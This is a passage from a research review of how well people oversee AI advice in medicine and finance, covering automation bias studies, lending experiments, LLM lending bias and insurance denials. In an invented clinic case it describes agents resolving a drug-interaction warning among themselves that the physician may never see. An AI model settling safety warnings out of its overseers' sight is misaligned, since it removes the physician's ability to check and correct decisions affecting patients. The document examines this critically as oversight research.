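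If the bank rates the consequence of each step as low, no step can exceed medium risk under Kandikatla and Radeljić's rule, and monitoring seems sufficient. The same chain is high-risk if the bank rates the result instead. The clinical scale has a similar weakness when applied one action at a time, though Liu and Liu's description of reach in time could reveal the problem. The DRCF's operator tier suits this case better because it covers the whole workflow. The DRCF also warns that users may struggle to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, a pattern that Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* calls "action bundling".

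Requiring approval for every step would lead to consent fatigue, which Digital Watch describes as people beginning to approve requests without thinking because they receive them constantly. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval, and these should apply to the combined effect of its actions. For example, the bank could let the agents request documents freely but require an officer's approval before they close any file without a loan.

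### The clinic and the bank, step by step

The table classifies the two invented cases, assuming that the physician must sign the prescription and the loan officer must approve the letter. Liu and Liu designed their scale for medicine, so applying it to the bank is an analogy.

| Step | Main function | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic** | | |
| The history agent questions the patient | Acquiring information | A3, since nobody approves the questions |
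| The history agent summarises her answers and record | Acquiring and analysing information | A0 |
| The diagnosis agent proposes an infection and an antibiotic | Analysis and decision | A1 |
| The interaction agent checks the drug and warns about warfarin | Analysis | A1 |
| The orchestrator returns the case, and the diagnosis agent changes the drug | Decision | A1, or A3 if resolving a warning counts as an action |
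| The interaction agent finds no problem with nitrofurantoin | Analysis | A1 |
| The ordering agent drafts the prescription, and the physician releases it | Action | A2 |
| **Bank** | | |
| The document agent collects the papers and extracts income and debts | Acquiring information | A0 |
| The scoring agent estimates a 9% chance of default | Analysis | A0 |
| The fraud agent finds no forgery or stolen identity | Analysis | A0 |
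| The system applies the 8% limit and recommends refusal | Decision | A1 |
| The letter agent drafts the refusal, and the loan officer releases it | Action | A2 |

Both systems are roughly assistants on the DRCF's tiers, because they plan and propose but leave execution to a person. Kandikatla and Radeljić's rule would put a human in command of both, since the agents strongly influence decisions that can do serious harm. The loan officer who sees only the refusal letter is not in command, because she cannot weigh the electrician's circumstances.

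The orchestrator's step is the hardest to classify. Advice normally goes to a person, but here the warning goes to another agent, which acts on it. The agents have resolved a safety warning that the physician may never see, although strictly they have only revised their advice, since nothing has yet left the system. The hospital should count this as a delegated action and decide explicitly whether to allow it.

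If the hospital stopped requiring the physician's signature, the last clinic step would become bounded delegated action and the system would become an operator. The earlier steps would stay the same, because the agents already carry them out without her.

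## Automation bias: how clinicians respond to AI advice

Requiring a physician to sign every order protects patients only if the physician notices which orders are wrong. Researchers usually test this by planting errors in an AI system's advice and counting how many clinicians follow the incorrect advice. Many do, but it is less clear why. Most of the experiments also contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate.

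### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors this can cause. A person makes an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice.

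Suppose the woman in the clinic also has a fever and an aching back, which point to a kidney infection. The physician makes a commission error if she accepts the diagnosis agent's proposal of a bladder infection without asking about other symptoms. She makes an omission error if she doesn't open the record because the interaction agent, whose list is missing warfarin, gave no warning.

Another reason she could sign a wrong order is complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring complacency, describes it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, which results in failures. A complacent physician signs the fortieth order without reading it because the first thirty-nine were fine. Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* links both to a lack of attention.

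Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first idea considered, including one's own. A physician who already suspects a bladder infection may read the whole record but make too little of a fever. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* measured automation bias and anchoring separately in six breast radiologists who read 200 mammograms. In deliberately discordant cases, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time and anchoring 33.9%. With only six readers, the difference is too small to say which is the bigger problem.

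Following the system can also be reasonable. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a physician 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and she is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, while she is right and the AI is wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 83% of the time (19 in 23). If she has no other information, she should always defer to it, even though she would then catch none of its errors. Her trust is justified, and it becomes automation bias only if she neglected evidence that could have shown which answer was right.

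Finally, she may have false information. If the history agent wrongly reports normal kidney function and she cannot see the test result, she will choose the wrong dose however carefully she thinks.

A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't prove automation bias. To show it, researchers need to test clinicians who have evidence against the advice, and compare their decisions with what clinicians decide when they get no advice or get it from another source.

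### Long watches and rare errors

Psychologists studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, for decades before clinics used AI, and two of their findings matter for reviewers.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that people become worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task. Several of the studies it cites found that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Someone whose whole job is to review AI outputs is in a similar position to these operators, more so than a physician who signs orders between appointments.

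People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied a system's reliability. Participants detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who performed the task by hand. Operators of extremely reliable systems, which fail once in 10 million hours, tend to underestimate the chance of any failure.

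According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal, which gives the reviewer less to examine than a false alarm would. This is a concern for screening, where most patients are healthy, and for drug-interaction checks, where most prescriptions are safe.

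### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine predates most clinical use of language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

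The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column, calculated from these results, shows the AI error rate above which review by similar radiologists would reduce the number of errors.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | AI error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
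| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The catch rate, *d*, is the third column, and the false override rate, *f*, is 100% minus the second column. For the inexperienced readers, both are about 20%. They moved away from right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their corrections were no better than chance. The very experienced readers caught 45.5% of wrong suggestions and overrode 17.7% of right ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but a hospital would still get fewer errors by using the AI alone unless the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

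This calculation is strict, because BI-RADS has several categories and a rating one step away from the official answer counts as an error. The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that no patient's care was at stake and that the AI's error rate was much higher than in systems now in use. He accepts the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in a clinic.

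In a more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later the readers saw the same 60 again, with a commercial AI product's marks on suspicious regions. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

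On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, and the readers had found many of the same cancers six weeks earlier. With the AI, their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images (0.44 against 0.47), which fits with a less thorough search.

False alarms did not have this effect. On healthy breasts that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false mark. However, more marks would slow readers down, as they took a median of 25 seconds over an image with none and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

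There were only ten readers, and all of them read without the AI first, so something else that changed between the two sessions could have contributed. But that alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points among experienced specialists.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Language models give their advice in prose, usually with reasons, and physicians can often choose whether to consult them. Qazi and colleagues tested this arrangement in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (released in 2025 and published in NEJM AI in 2026). The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

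Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

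Three physicians scored the quality of the reasoning in the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%.

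The 14-point drop is an average over six cases, and the model's advice contained errors in only three of them. If the physicians' scores were unaffected in the other three, they fell by an average of about 28 points in the cases with flawed advice.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training are not enough to prevent the loss, but it cannot show whether the training helped. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss. The trial therefore does not support the claim in Ashoo (2026), *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, that the training made no difference.

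Qazi and colleagues measured how well physicians reasoned, not how many errors they spotted. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which researchers asked junior clinicians to find the hallucinations, or fabricated statements, in medical information that GPT-4o generated. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, the catch rate used earlier for the loan reviewer, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

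They also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is a problem for any policy that relies on reviewers to focus their effort on the dangerous cases. The encounters were simulated. The clinicians were also junior, and senior physicians may do better, as the very experienced radiologists did. Ashoo does not report a false override rate, so we can't tell whether these clinicians would have made the information better or worse overall.

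### Machines, colleagues and plain misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. The group that received bad advice did worse than the group that received good advice, but errors in a textbook would presumably have the same effect.

The trial cannot settle this objection because it had no third group that received the same flawed text under a human colleague's name. If such a group had done just as badly, physicians would be no more likely to accept flawed advice from AI than from a colleague. A fourth group with no advice would have shown whether flawed advice is worse than none.

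An older experiment comes close to including the third group. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

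Both groups of physicians diagnosed far less accurately when the advice was wrong, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the "AI" advice as lower in quality than the "human" advice but followed it just as often. A hospital that surveys its physicians and finds them sceptical of AI therefore still knows little about whether they will follow its advice.

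Susceptibility to wrong advice varied widely. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received. None of the measured characteristics, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible.

On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about the psychology. People seem to rely on advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. But the source label may sometimes matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. Both experiments used short, fixed texts, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions might be more or less persuasive.

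Gaube, Suresh and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves. An AI system can offer its view first and on every case, so the ordinary tendency to rely too much on advice has many more chances to harm patients.

People have also performed worse with wrong AI advice than with none, missing things they would otherwise have noticed. When the AI was wrong, readers in the eye-tracking experiment found fewer cancers than they had unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell well below its baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations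 made their diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

### When the patients contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, participants never learned whether a diagnosis was right. Real physicians see some patients recover and others not, and might learn from this that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether this happens.

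Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The classification did not predict whether the drug would help. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

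The 105 physicians in this experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. Patients with the less favourable label were therefore less likely to get a drug that would have helped them just as much.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

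Following the label also kept the physicians from seeing the evidence against it. A physician who treated 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients left only six or seven untreated. About 70% of those, four or five people, would have recovered on their own. She would have had to notice these recoveries and compare them with the results of the two dozen patients she had treated. A clinic that acts on an AI's classification has the same difficulty, since it seldom sees how its patients would have done if it had treated them differently.

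Vinas and colleagues concede they cannot rule out that the physicians' trust in the system was justified, at least at the start. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and in their normal work they are right to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. This explanation fits their treatment decisions better than their ratings, because by the end every physician had seen 60 outcomes and still believed in a useless drug.

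Again, the result does not seem to depend on whether the classification comes from an AI. In an earlier version of the experiment with members of the public, the researchers had not said that the classification came from an AI, and the participants made the same mistakes. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not detectably affect how often they gave the drug.

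### Notes from real consultations

All of this evidence comes from simulations, while the main counter-evidence comes from working hospitals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then sends the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China.

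To test whether the specialists had copied the chatbot, the researchers compared their notes on patients who had used it with their notes on patients who had not. When the researchers tried to classify the notes by group, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt what the model had written.

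The trial provides good evidence against wholesale copying, but automation bias needn't involve copying. A specialist can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in her own words, and her note will look like any other. The researchers also planted no errors in the reports, so the trial didn't measure how often specialists catch them. If the chatbot was usually right, specialists who followed it blindly would often have written much the same thing as those who ignored it.

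Other results from the trial suggest that the reports had some influence. The specialists' notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in 67% of cases and openly disagreed in very few, with the rest left blank. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the features they valued. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot. These results don't show that the specialists relied on it too much, but 15 seconds is too short to check a history, a diagnosis and a list of tests against anything else.

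### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also under-rely on AI, rejecting its output when it is right. This can waste most of the benefit of a good system.

The usual example is a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American physicians worked through complex written cases, half with conventional resources only and half with GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it would have done much better by submitting its answers.

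The trial did not measure whether physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, and that some wrote poor prompts and so may never have received GPT-4's best answer. Poor prompting has little to do with trust, and fixing it would require a different way of presenting the case to the model.

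Physicians don't always resist AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest discomfort, played by a white man for half of them and by a Black woman for the others. The physicians answered four questions, saw or requested GPT-4's advice after each, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The study used a single case, and GPT-4 had received a written description of a heart tracing that the physicians had to interpret themselves. Still, the gains came from physicians replacing answers they had already given with better ones.

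Sánchez offers a hypothesis that would explain why physicians were too trusting in one experiment and too stubborn in another. Checking a mark on a mammogram means looking at the marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. A physician who could not solve the case alone often cannot tell whether the AI has solved it, so she will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, as the inexperienced radiologists did in almost equal proportion. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is correct, urging physicians to be more sceptical would mainly replace one kind of error with the other.

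### Better models and rarer errors

Most of these experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or a simulated system, all well behind the models of late 2026. One exception is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. But it planted errors in half the cases and compared an alternative way of presenting advice with the usual one, so it doesn't show how often physicians catch a newer model's own mistakes.

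Planted errors made up between a quarter and a half of the advice in the experiments on mammograms, X-rays and written cases. Systems in use can have much lower error rates. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%. In some of these, the model had misread an abbreviation, such as taking "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". The rate depends heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. Ashoo cites another 2026 study that checked medical assessments by models up to GPT-5 against the evidence and found hallucination rates of 34% to 37%.

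As errors become rarer, each one becomes harder to catch, even for a reviewer whose attention never flags. Suppose that a wrong output makes a physician suspicious 80% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the probability that her suspicion is justified is:

0.80*e* / (0.80*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*))

| AI's error rate | Chance that a suspicious output is really wrong |
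|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 3.4% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 7% |

At the error rates used in the experiments, a clinician should nearly always act on her doubts. At an error rate of 0.5%, thirteen of every fourteen doubts are false alarms, and each takes time to investigate. If she learns from experience, she will start to dismiss her doubts and catch a smaller share of the real errors. It would be odd to call this a bias, because she has a sensible reason to be less vigilant.

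Physicians may therefore receive wrong advice less often in practice than in the experiments, but be more likely to miss it when they do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* supports the claim that they would miss more, since people detected fewer failures in more reliable systems, but no trial has yet measured this for clinicians who use the best current models at their natural error rate. Such a trial would need to be very large, because at an error rate of 0.5%, a physician who reviewed 30 outputs a day would see a wrong one about every seven working days.

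The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Ashoo separates three checks: whether a cited source exists and contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it correctly, and whether the overall conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first takes minutes, but the third may require the physician to work through the evidence again herself. Ashoo notes that there is little direct research on whether physicians can find a mistake in the conclusion when every citation is accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

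Patients can still be safer with the better model. If a system errs in 3.4% of cases and its reviewer catches 15.8% of the errors, about 2.9% of cases go wrong. If a newer system errs in 0.5% of cases, only 0.5% go wrong even if the reviewer catches none of the errors. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the model, so a hospital that credits its reviewers with it could be badly unprepared when the model is used on a kind of patient it handles poorly.

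## Human review in lending, insurance claims and trading

Researchers have run fewer trials of human review in finance than in medicine, and the results usually take longer. A biopsy can show within days whether a radiologist was right, whereas a lender may need months to learn whether a borrower repays. Even a default does not prove the approval was a mistake, because a bank that lends to people with a 9% chance of default expects about 9% of them to default. Studies of lending therefore tend to compare average scores or profits rather than the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers in finance also often work under targets that reward speed or volume, such as the number of loans they approve. But several of the finance experiments took place inside working lenders with real money at stake, and such realistic conditions are rare in the medical research.

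### Predicting default with an algorithm's help

Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to estimate the chance of default on 40 past loans. Participants saw seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and credit score, and an algorithm had made its own estimates from the same facts. The researchers scored each estimate from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect) and paid participants more for greater accuracy.

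| Who made the estimate, and with what | Average score |
|---|---|
| Participants with the loan file only | 0.757 |
| Participants with the file and the algorithm's estimate | 0.802 |
| Participants who gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and could revise | 0.813 |
| Participants with the file and the algorithm's estimate, who learned the outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 |

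Participants did better with the algorithm than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. They had no information the algorithm didn't have, and they could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. The task was also hard. Because 26% of the loans defaulted, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than the participants who saw the file and the estimate together.

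Learning the outcomes made participants less accurate. After seeing whether a loan had defaulted, many began to give extreme answers such as 0%. A bank that trains its officers by showing them the outcomes of individual loans could have the same problem.

The loan data did not include race or gender, so Green and Chen looked for bias in a parallel experiment on releasing defendants before trial. Participants tended to estimate a higher risk than the algorithm did for black defendants and a lower risk for white ones. Participants in both experiments were members of the public, and loan officers might do better, especially if they have information about the borrower that the algorithm lacks.

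### What loan officers can add

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 trade creditors, firms that let business customers pay later. All used a service whose AI model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering that limit and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

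Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the firms with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. The model probably had little data on these companies. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. The lenders therefore seem to have added information that the model lacked.

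Discretion led to worse payment when several lenders competed for the same customer. The firms may have accepted this risk on purpose, since orders grew 68% more in the group with the slider. However, two months is a short time to judge credit. Many firms without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less rather than people with a machine.

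A Chinese small-business lender let an AI model decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought back loan officers, who now make the final decision after an online meeting of about half an hour with the applicant. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

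Officers added more value when their notes recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as a family's willingness to support the borrower or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, probably because they were tired. In July 2024 the company began including loan quality in officers' evaluations. This reduced the harm from personal ties and approval targets, but the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to fatigue and distrust of the AI grew.

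The officers' average advantage over the AI is less certain, because the researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the smaller loans the AI recommended. The officers lent 161,846 yuan on average, whereas the AI recommended 126,947. If smaller loans are easier to repay, the AI's recommendations would have earned more than estimated.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, which is evidence against leaving the complicated cases to people.

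This is probably because complexity and missing information are different problems. An algorithm can weigh an applicant's six debts and four sources of income better than a person can. It has very little data on a new business with no accounts, and a reviewer may be able to fill the gap by talking to the owner.

Officers can also correct an algorithm without new information. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loans with an algorithm's help. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a small number of corrections that evaluators made when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but their disagreements were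 more often right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

### Biased advice and biased reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant for a loan or a job from each of 12 pairs. The "borrowers" had earlier received money in a game and decided how much to return. Bankers earned more if they chose someone who had returned more.

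Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when working without AI but did not favour them with the fair AI, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They therefore failed to correct the system's bias. They also added their own, since those who had said they preferred a certain gender or nationality acted on that preference to the same extent with or without AI.

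The professionals often overrode the AI, so blind obedience does not explain this result. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They rejected much useful advice without filtering out the discrimination, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The experiment paid them for choosing good performers, not for being fair, which may have discouraged them from correcting the bias. But many employers' incentives are similar, and in interviews afterwards participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

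A reviewer's bias can also be strongest in the weakest cases. Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, gave 720 loan officers in Egypt past loan applications with randomly chosen names. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name, mostly because they were generous to men with weak applications. The experiment did not involve AI, but officers with this bias might approve bad loans to men that an algorithm had refused.

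Better information may help human reviewers. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made more accurate and less gender-biased decisions when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

Language models can be biased too. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gave several generations of models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, a set of slides on this work by Bowen, Price and colleagues, puts the average difference in interest rates at 0.35 percentage points.

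A loan officer who reviews one file at a time is unlikely to notice such a difference, because either rate would look normal for a single borrower. To detect it, the bank would have to compare many decisions or rerun the same application with a different name. Bowen and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt reduced the disparities, so testing the model in advance could help more than asking officers to be vigilant.

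### CredWise and the limits of a confined agent

There is still little direct evidence on how loan officers respond to LLM advice, though researchers have registered trials. Castro's *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (2026) describes one at a commercial bank that has introduced a generative AI tool for assessing credit. Half the branches get a colleague who helps others use the tool, and the trial measures the quality of the officers' decisions. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a planned trial that will give randomly chosen loan officers an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending.

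For now, banks seem to use AI mainly to gather and update information for loan files. An accounting adviser told Thomson Reuters (2026) that AI updates credit scores and property values, while people still decide how much to set aside for bad loans. Mistakes in the AI's work can still mislead those people, as happened when the document agent missed the electrician's second bank account.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents a prototype that limits a credit agent to a few tools. A router sends each request to the right component. A conventional statistical model estimates the applicant's chance of default, and another component lists the facts that raised or lowered the estimate. Other components find relevant passages in the lending policy or answer questions from a database of loans. The agent can read approved tables in the database but cannot change them, and nothing it writes alters the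 risk estimate. A person receives all the results, separated by source, and makes the decision.

This design prevents some serious mistakes, such as an agent deleting records or presenting its own guess as the model's estimate. Tiwari tested the components separately. The router handled 43 of 45 requests correctly, the policy search put the right passage first for 26 of 28 questions, and the database component passed all six of its tests. The test of the complete system used one applicant and checked only that the package was complete. No loan officers took part, so it is unknown whether CredWise would help them make better decisions.

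Loan officers would certainly have errors to correct. In a test on 56,311 loans from 2018, the risk model marked 22,091 as likely defaults, but borrowers had repaid 16,342 of these, or 74%. An officer who refused every marked applicant would turn away nearly three good borrowers for each bad one. To do much better, she would probably need information beyond the 18 facts the model uses, and CredWise collects no additional information from the applicant.

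### Insurance claims denied in bulk

In health insurance, the main dispute is over whether reviewers examine cases at all. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor could deny the claim without opening the patient's file, and could sign many denials at once. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

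At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputes ProPublica's account, describing PXDX as simple software for matching codes, not AI. It also says the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care.

If the figures are right, the doctors could stop a denial but lacked the information to know which ones to stop. Their catch rate and false override rate must both have been close to zero, so the review left the software's error rate almost unchanged. That error rate could still be low, since a simple rule may work well for routine tests. Even so, Cigna would in effect have delegated the denials to software, with the doctors' signatures adding no protection.

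Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is more about pressure on reviewers. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, to override doctors and end older patients' care too early. They also allege that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says its medical directors make them under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided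 whether the allegations are true.

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on patients winning more than 90% of their appeals. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. For 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 denials never appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. Appeals are also too rare to make up for poor review before a denial.

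A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures come from the company's own data, but they do not show whether software caused the increase or how many refusals were wrong.

### Trading faster than a person can approve

Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital started using new code that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. Incoming orders activated old, defective code on the eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

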